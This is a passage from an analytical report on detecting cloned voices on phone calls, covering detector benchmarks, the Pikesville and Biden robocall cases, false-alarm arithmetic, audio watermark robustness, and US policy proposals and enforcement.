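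A larger comparison from 2026 supports that. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* scored 16 detectors on 4,524 clips of real speech and commercial clones. Pindrop came fourth with 95.05% accuracy. It wrongly flagged 6.2% of the real clips and missed 3.7% of the fakes. It took 0.28 seconds per clip, compared with about a second for the three systems ranked above it, and speed matters for the first tenet. The nine open-source detectors scored between 48% and 63%, when guessing would give 50%. Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI, has worked with the top-ranked company, Resemble AI, on another project. In a later edition, 13 of 28 systems exceeded 95%.

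Open detectors did just as poorly in another test. In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) ran eight of them on speech from ten recent generators. They measured equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where a detector misses fakes as often as it flags real speech. Guessing gives 50%. The best detector scored 28.98%, and five were close to chance or worse. MP3 compression alone raised the best detector's error rate from 26.7% to 48.4%. White noise lowered its error rate, perhaps because Sharma and Wang distorted only the fakes, so the noise itself became a clue.

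These failures show how quickly detectors can go out of date, but not that Pindrop's detector fails, since it was not in the test and trains on far more data. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026), a detector with an equal error rate of 0.83% on familiar generators did worse on eight unfamiliar ones. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) describes a similar drop in performance when researchers moved from laboratory audio to deepfakes that circulated in 2024.

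Other evidence supports Balasubramaniyan's view that new generators share traits with old ones. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) found that a detector trained on very varied data also worked on speech from nine commercial services that were not in its training data. This suggests that companies with large collections of audio have an advantage.

The test closest to a bank's situation comes from Microsoft, which sells voice biometrics. Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025), in *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, had 80 participants phone call-centre agents and play the parts of customers and fraudsters, using ten speech generators and at least 16 types of phone. With the false alarm rate set at 1%, their preferred detector caught 88.2% of the fakes fed directly into the phone, but only 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker, which is roughly how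 the reporters attacked Lloyds and Santander.

Delgado and colleagues also found that training on audio from real phone calls often helped more than using a larger model. Pindrop has analyzed billions of calls, so it should benefit from this. But neither NPR nor Podonos tested Pindrop's detector over a phone line, so the evidence for its performance there comes from the company's own figures.

### The Pikesville recording

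In January 2024 a recording spread online in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Pindrop compared it with a speech Eiswert gave in 2018. The company concluded that someone had altered the recording but that it "lacked the definitive features of AI-generated synthetic speech". It said it was 97% certain.

In April 2024, however, Baltimore County's police chief, Robert McCullough, said there was conclusive evidence that the recording was not authentic and that AI had generated it, according to Michigan Public (2024). Officers arrested the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien. Lyu told The Banner, a Baltimore newspaper, that the clip was "not a challenging case for the algorithms". Lyu heard a flat tone typical of AI and signs that someone had joined separate pieces together. Pindrop was therefore probably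 right that someone had edited the clip, but wrong about whether AI had generated it.

Newsday reported that in April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea to one misdemeanour, disrupting school operations, and received four months in jail. In an Alford plea, a defendant acknowledges the evidence without directly admitting guilt. There was no trial at which experts could dispute how the recording was made, so the court did not settle the technical question.

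If the police are right, Pindrop was wrong about the Pikesville clip despite being 97% certain, in the same year that it was correct about the Biden recording with 99% certainty. Such percentages describe how well a recording fits the patterns a model has learned, and they can be badly off for audio that someone has cut up and recompressed. The mistake also matters more than a missed clone on a bank call, because a finding of "no clear AI" makes a damaging recording look more genuine, whatever qualifications come with it. According to a 2025 guide for reporters in the Columbia Journalism Review, research suggests that no tool can reliably determine whether a clip like Pikesville's is real.

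### How many alarms are right

A bank also needs to know how often an alarm is correct, which depends on how rare clones are. Pindrop forecast an overall fraud rate of one in 730 calls for 2024. If every fraudster used a cloned voice, a bank that received 73,000 calls would get 100 from clones at that rate. A detector that caught 99% of clones and had a false alarm rate of 1% would flag 99 clones and 729 of the 72,900 genuine callers, so only about 12% of its alarms would be correct.

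The table repeats this calculation with other error rates. All the rows are illustrative, because the published rates come from tests that differ from a bank's calls.

| Detector | Clones flagged | Genuine callers flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% caught, 1% false alarms | 99 | 729 | 12% |
| 99% caught, 0.1% false alarms | 99 | 73 | 58% |
| Pindrop's rates in the Podonos test | 96 | 4,520 | 2% |
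| Microsoft's rates for loudspeaker fakes | 76 | 729 | 9% |

The false alarm rate matters far more here than the share of clones caught. Pindrop could presumably lower its 6.2% false alarm rate by raising its threshold, but it would then miss more fakes. Clones are also much rarer than one call in 730. Pindrop's confirmed machine-voice fraud implies a rate of roughly one in 66,000. At that rate, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would flag more than 600 genuine callers for every clone.

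Checking other signals besides the voice helps a great deal. Suppose that 90% of cloned calls but only 5% of genuine ones come from a phone the bank has not seen before, and that whether the phone is new is unrelated to how the caller sounds. If the bank acts only when the voice is flagged and the phone is new, it stops 89 clones, ten fewer than with the voice check alone, and troubles 36 genuine customers, so 71% of its alarms are correct. This is the best argument for the layered approach that Balasubramaniyan recommends.

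Combining signals does not eliminate false alarms, however. Pindrop says that Protect, its fraud-detection product, catches 80% of fraud with a false positive rate under 0.5%, as Biometric Update reported. If one call in 730 is fraudulent, a rate of 0.5% would mean about 365 false alarms for every 80 frauds caught. That is acceptable if an alarm leads to one more security question, but not if the bank hangs up. Male suggests that a company should get its false alarm rate down to 0.1% before it refuses calls automatically, and admits that no detector achieves that without tuning. Reality Defender's own product flagged 53.7% of real clips in the Podonos test.

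### Honest callers with synthetic voices

By 2026, machines on the line were often legitimate callers, but all of these calculations treat them as attackers. Male writes that AI agents make 3–5% of incoming calls to Reality Defender's customers and that most are legitimate, such as a traveler's assistant rebooking a flight or a clinic's bot checking a patient's insurance.

If 3% of the imagined bank's 73,000 calls came from honest AI agents, the detector that catches 99% of machine voices and wrongly flags 1% of human ones would flag about 2,170 agents, 99 clones and 710 humans. About three quarters of its alarms would be for machine voices, up from 12%, but only 3% would be for clones. As more customers use AI agents, a liveness test can therefore become less useful against fraud even though a larger share of its alarms are correct.

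Blocking every synthetic voice would therefore turn away customers, as Male argues. It would also shut out people with disabilities who rely on synthetic voices. Carter Huffman of the voice-AI company Modulate said in PodRocket's *Deepfake Detection with Voice AI* that detection systems must consider this group. But letting every bot through is no better. Mauskar described a retailer that found AI bots making thousands of calls to request $21 refunds, which were too small to need approval.

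Pindrop and other suppliers were adding continuous fraud and agent detection to live conversations in October 2026, according to *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* (McConvey, 2026). Mauskar expects contact centres to need ways of telling good synthetic voices from bad ones. The sound of the voice will rarely be enough, because an honest assistant and a refund bot can use the same text-to-speech engine and would then leave similar fakeprints. Some bots press keys instead of speaking, so there is no voice to analyse.

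The company needs to know whether a customer authorised the machine to call. Engineers are drafting a standard that would let bots on the web sign their requests cryptographically, so that a site can check who sent them. Male notes that phone calls have no equivalent.

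## What AI companies, phone carriers and lawmakers should do

Because no detector catches every clone, much depends on what others do before a call reaches a bank. In his Senate statement of December 2023, Balasubramaniyan made five recommendations to Congress:

1. Direct NIST to create testing and certification standards for liveness and deepfake detection.
2. Set up a pilot programme in which industry and the federal government use liveness detection against deepfakes.
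3. Require social media platforms to tag content that AI has generated or manipulated.
4. Explore incentives for companies and carriers to offer consumers voice biometrics and liveness detection, as part of defence in depth.
5. Promote watermarking, which hides a signal in a recording so that software can later recognise its origin, for human and AI-made content alike, while recognising that it is not enough alone.

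Certification, the pilot programme and the incentives would all enlarge Pindrop's market. The incentives would enlarge it most, since Congress would be encouraging carriers and companies to offer exactly what Pindrop sells. Certification is still a good idea, because banks can't easily compare vendors' published accuracy figures, which come from tests with different clips and thresholds. An official test over real phone lines could also hurt Pindrop's reputation as easily as help it.

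Only the tagging rule would require private companies to do anything, and it would not apply to phone calls. Balasubramaniyan also asked the makers of voice-cloning software to check whose voice they are copying, but he made that request seven weeks after the list.

### Consent before cloning

After tracing the fake Biden robocall to ElevenLabs' software, Balasubramaniyan suggested that voice-cloning companies ensure that consent for a clone "is actually coming from a real human". In late 2024, he told Krietzberg, host of the podcast The Deep View: Conversations, that someone may use another AI tool to pass the consent check. For example, if a service asks the speaker to read a consent sentence aloud, an attacker could have a clone from a second service read it.

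A liveness test might stop that, but not an accomplice who reads the sentence in their own voice. The service also has to compare the consenting voice with the recording it is about to clone. Those two checks are Pindrop's two main products. Balasubramaniyan told Krietzberg that adding security was technically easy, because a generator need only send its audio to a service like Pindrop's. He said companies that hadn't done so were putting other things first, such as features that bring in revenue.

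ElevenLabs relied on lighter controls in January 2024. It required customers to pay by credit card to clone a voice, and allowed clones of politicians if the result was clearly parody, according to *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024). Five of its 40 staff handled content moderation. A person familiar with the matter told the reporters that ElevenLabs suspended the account of the robocall's maker once it traced the clip. Requiring a credit card helps to identify a culprit afterwards, but it did not prevent the Biden clone.

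Consumer Reports assessed six voice-cloning products in March 2025 and found that most had no meaningful safeguards against fraud or misuse, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*. In April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED with questions similar to Balasubramaniyan's: whether they verify consent, whether they require real-time audio for it, and how they determine that the audio is genuine.

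Better consent checks would still miss many attackers, because someone who runs an open-source model on their own computer can remove the check. Balasubramaniyan told Krietzberg that fraudsters had begun with commercial tools but were increasingly using open-source ones, which are cheaper and easier to get. He counted 358 voice-cloning tools in March 2024, up from 120 three months earlier.

### How an audio watermark works

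Balasubramaniyan told the Senate that watermarks have the same weakness. They need the cooperation of whoever makes the recording, whereas liveness detection is passive and works on any recording. He also warned that phone lines could damage a watermark through narrow bandwidth, noise, echo, lost data and repeated conversion between formats. He concluded that watermarks should supplement liveness detection.

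Watermarking software makes changes to the sound that are too small for listeners to notice but that a matching detector can find. With the simplest watermarks, the detector can determine only whether the mark is present. Others carry a string of bits, which can identify the model that produced the speech. The detector reads the bits from a clip and counts how many match the expected string (Wen, Innuganti and colleagues, *SoK*, 2025).

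An unmarked clip should match about half the bits by chance. Suppose the string has 32 bits and the detector requires at least 28 to match. If the bits behave like coin tosses, an unmarked clip will pass about once in 100,000 tries. So a watermark can produce far fewer false alarms than the liveness detectors in published tests, as long as enough bits survive.

Wen and colleagues found that none of the nine watermarking schemes they tested withstood all 22 kinds of interference, which included compression, playing the audio aloud and re-recording it, and AI software that re-creates the speech.

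AI software does the most damage to watermarks. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) tested two leading watermarks, AudioSeal and WavMark, and a new one. The table shows the percentage of marked clips that each detector recognised when set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked clips. EnCodec, Mimi, SNAC and NanoCodec are neural codecs, AI programs that compress speech into a code and rebuild it.

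| What happened to the clip | AudioSeal | WavMark | Juvela's watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 96.8 |
| Opus compression at 32 kbit/s | 100 | 100 | 92.4 |
| Removal of sound above 4,000 hertz | 100 | 100 | 69.4 |
| Room echo | 81.7 | 100 | 25.4 |
| EnCodec at 6 kbit/s | 62.7 | 0.5 | 97.9 |
| Mimi | 1.3 | 0.2 | 83.6 |
| SNAC | 1.0 | 1.1 | 80.0 |
| NanoCodec | 0.9 | 0.4 | 77.2 |

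The AudioSeal and WavMark watermarks remain detectable after ordinary compression and after a phone line removes high frequencies. But if a fraudster runs a clone through a freely available neural codec, the watermark detectors do no better than chance. Juvela's watermark is much more detectable after neural codecs, including NanoCodec, which was not part of its training, but it does worse on echo and phone-like filtering.

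*DuraMark* (2026) describes a different watermark, hidden in the duration of speech sounds. Its detector recognised more than 95% of marked clips after they were processed with several neural codecs, though the test did not include Mimi, SNAC or NanoCodec. Some future watermarks may therefore survive neural codecs.

### Watermarks on a phone line

Balasubramaniyan's worry about phone lines is partly out of date, because a watermark can survive a phone line if its designers plan for one. In *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking* (2026), a watermark designed for high-quality audio failed on some clips of telephone speech. It occupied frequencies between about 2,150 and 7,320 hertz, which carried only 4.5% of a phone call's energy. When the researchers moved it to between 345 and 3,618 hertz, the detector verified all 72 phone clips under all eight kinds of interference.

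Internet calls are less predictable. *Ultrasound Watermark* (2026), a system meant to counter phone scams, recognised 98% of marked speech in one common call format but also wrongly flagged 19% of unmarked speech as marked. In three other formats it recognised 8% or less of marked speech, and a bank cannot choose the format of a stranger's call.

A company's own tool can fail on a phone recording, as happened with the Biden robocall. ElevenLabs' classifier recognised Pindrop's cleaned-up copy but not the attorney general's copy. According to Murphy and colleagues, a moderator on ElevenLabs' support channel said the classifier needed the raw file, which investigators of a phone call rarely have.

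### What critics of labelling say

In 2024 Kevin Klyman and Renée DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks* that watermarks have three weaknesses. Developers who adapt a model can usually remove its watermark, and some open models will never have one. Propagandists can also forge a watermark to make a genuine recording look AI-made, a tactic that becomes more effective as the public comes to trust watermarks.

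Lisinska and Castro (2024), in *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short*, add that the lack of a label does not prove that a clip is real, because the clip may come from an open model or from a country with no labelling rules. They also argue that a label does not undo the harm, because a fake can humiliate someone even when everyone knows it is fake.

Balasubramaniyan's call for layered defences is a good answer to missing watermarks. Suppose that 60% of the clones that reach a bank come from services that add a watermark, and that it survives in 90% of those. The bank would recognise 54 of every 100 clones with few false alarms, and liveness detection would need to find only the other 46. The benefit would shrink as fraudsters moved to tools that don't add watermarks. Legitimate AI assistants would also carry the watermark, so it would show only that a machine was speaking.

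Combining detection methods helps less against forged watermarks. If a newsroom finds an AI watermark in a recording but no other sign of synthesis, it has to decide which result to trust. No combination of detectors addresses the objection that a labelled fake can still do harm.

Lisinska and Castro would rather have publishers voluntarily label all kinds of content with secure information about its origin. They argue that removing a label from a trustworthy recording does little damage, whereas removing one from a dangerous fake may lead people to believe it. Balasubramaniyan's fifth recommendation partly matches their proposal, since it also covers human-made content. *CallShield* (2026) applies a similar idea to phone calls by hiding short messages in live speech to authenticate the caller. Its designers found that messages often did not survive intact, and added error correction because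 watermarking alone was "insufficient for secure communication".

### Carriers and the person called

No bank software protects a grandmother who hears her grandson's cloned voice on the phone. Balasubramaniyan told Krietzberg that carriers must find a way to warn her that she is on a deepfake call. He thought regulation could require this or carriers could charge for it, and said he would buy such a package for his parents.

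Pindrop already sells in this market. Shahbuddin (2024), in *Catching the Next Biden Deepfake Robocall*, announced a partnership with YouMail, whose sensors monitor calls across the major US carriers. The partnership lets carriers that use YouMail's service block political robocalls that Pindrop's software marks as deepfakes. A rule requiring warnings would give Pindrop many more potential customers.

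Warning someone during a live call is harder than blocking a recorded message that goes to thousands of people. The carrier would have to analyse the sound of private conversations, and Balasubramaniyan did not address the privacy problem. Because cloned voices are rare, most warnings would probably be false alarms about real relatives. After a few of these, a grandmother might well ignore a correct warning.

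In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US carriers, proposed that callers disclose their use of AI-generated voices. The FCC also asked for information on technology that could alert people to such calls.

The FCC's later proposals deal more with who is calling than with whether the voice is real. In October 2025 it proposed making caller information more reliable, according to Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling*. In April 2026 its chairman proposed requiring carriers to know more about the companies that pass calls to them, and cutting off access to US networks for those that enable illegal robocalls. That resembles the "know your customer" rules for banks, which Balasubramaniyan has recommended as a model.

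### Clear rules for the "gray area"

On Politico's technology podcast in January 2024, Balasubramaniyan urged policymakers to act now. That autumn, he told Krietzberg that he disliked over-regulation, which could discourage good uses such as giving the actor Val Kilmer his voice back. He preferred a law like the CAN-SPAM Act, which makes email marketers in the US identify their messages and let people unsubscribe.

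He thought such rules would work on people in a "gray area" who are unsure what the law allows, such as the consultant behind the Biden robocall. He thought criminals in other countries would ignore the rules, so only detection would catch them. In S&P Global's *AI deepfake detection gains urgency ahead of US election* (2024), he said that companies had a critical role "while regulation is being worked out". He also advised governments to train staff to recognise deepfakes, which is in tension with his view that people cannot recognise them by ear.

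The case of the consultant, Steve Kramer, is a good test of this argument. Two weeks after the primary, the FCC confirmed that existing restrictions on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" covered AI voices, so callers generally need the recipient's prior consent to use them. But that September, the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) fined Kramer $6 million for making 9,581 calls display a number belonging to the household of a New Hampshire political operative, rather than for using a cloned voice. The law against misleading caller ID does not depend on a call's content, and a cloned voice serves only as further evidence of harmful intent.

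Call records did more than audio analysis to identify Kramer as the person responsible. Investigators traced the calls back from the carrier, Lingo Telecom, through the companies that had placed them. Pindrop's analysis has a small part in the order, although S&P Global's interviewer credited it with leading to the fine. A footnote cites Balasubramaniyan's article on which software made the voice. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had first sought, WBUR (2024) reported.

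New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer, who admitted arranging the calls but said he wanted to warn the public about AI. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of 11 charges of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, according to Ramer in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. The defence argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, that the message never gave Biden's name, and that Biden was not a declared candidate there. The verdict lends some support to Balasubramaniyan's call for clearer rules, since those arguments concerned how an older election law applied to an unusual primary.

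Clear rules also need enforcement. That November, after Kramer failed to appear in a civil case, a federal judge ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters and banned him from similar conduct nationwide. Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025) reported that he refused to pay that sum or the FCC's fine.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court held, in a case about other companies, that an FCC fine does not by itself oblige anyone to pay. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ’s Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that the Justice Department must first sue and win, and that the defendant can have a jury trial. The heavy fines Balasubramaniyan wants for people who break the rules may therefore deter less than their size suggests.

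### Pindrop's requests since 2025

The later policy statements come mostly from Pindrop as a company. In comments on the White House's planned AI Action Plan, Pindrop (2025) backed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which has little to do with cloned voices on the phone. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent.

The company itself asked the government to encourage real-time deepfake detection in critical infrastructure, add liveness detection to "know your customer" checks in industries such as banking and telecommunications, and promote liveness detection as a standard. All three would enlarge its market. It also proposed a summit on voice fraud and regulatory sandboxes, in which financial companies could test AI under federal supervision. Its five main requests did not include watermarks or consent to cloning, which would put duties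 on AI companies.

The White House released the plan on 23 July 2025, but IAPP noted that it was only advisory. In *A Smart Start* that December, Pindrop's chief legal officer, Cerda (2025), supported a bill that would double the maximum fine for AI-assisted fraud to $2 million, and praised it for avoiding "prescriptive technical mandates". That is hard to reconcile with Pindrop's wish for a liveness standard, unless the standard is voluntary. Tougher penalties would also do little to stop the foreign criminals who Balasubramaniyan says don't care about regulation.

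Pindrop made the most openly commercial request in March 2026. Its *Request for Information (RFI) Related to Comprehensive Regulations to Uncover Suspicious Healthcare* (2026) urged the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid to put deepfake detection and voice authentication in its call centres.

### Impersonation bills and labelling laws

In Congress, the AI Fraud Accountability Act comes closest to what Balasubramaniyan asked for in 2023. It would make using a convincing digital impersonation to defraud someone a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. It would also have NIST convene a working group and publish best practices, updated yearly, for detecting and tracing such impersonations. Those practices would fall short of the certification he wanted, but they would give buyers some independent guidance. Senators introduced the bill in March 2026 and sent it to the Commerce Committee,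 according to Biometric Update, and a companion bill went to the House.

Labelling laws have moved faster. Lisinska and Castro list an EU requirement that AI providers add machine-readable marks to synthetic output, and Chinese rules from 2023 that require watermarks. California's AI Transparency Act, signed in September 2024, requires large providers to offer a free detection tool and to put a hidden, lasting label in the content their systems generate. The act covers only providers with more than a million monthly users, so it probably excludes many of the voice-cloning tools Balasubramaniyan counted.
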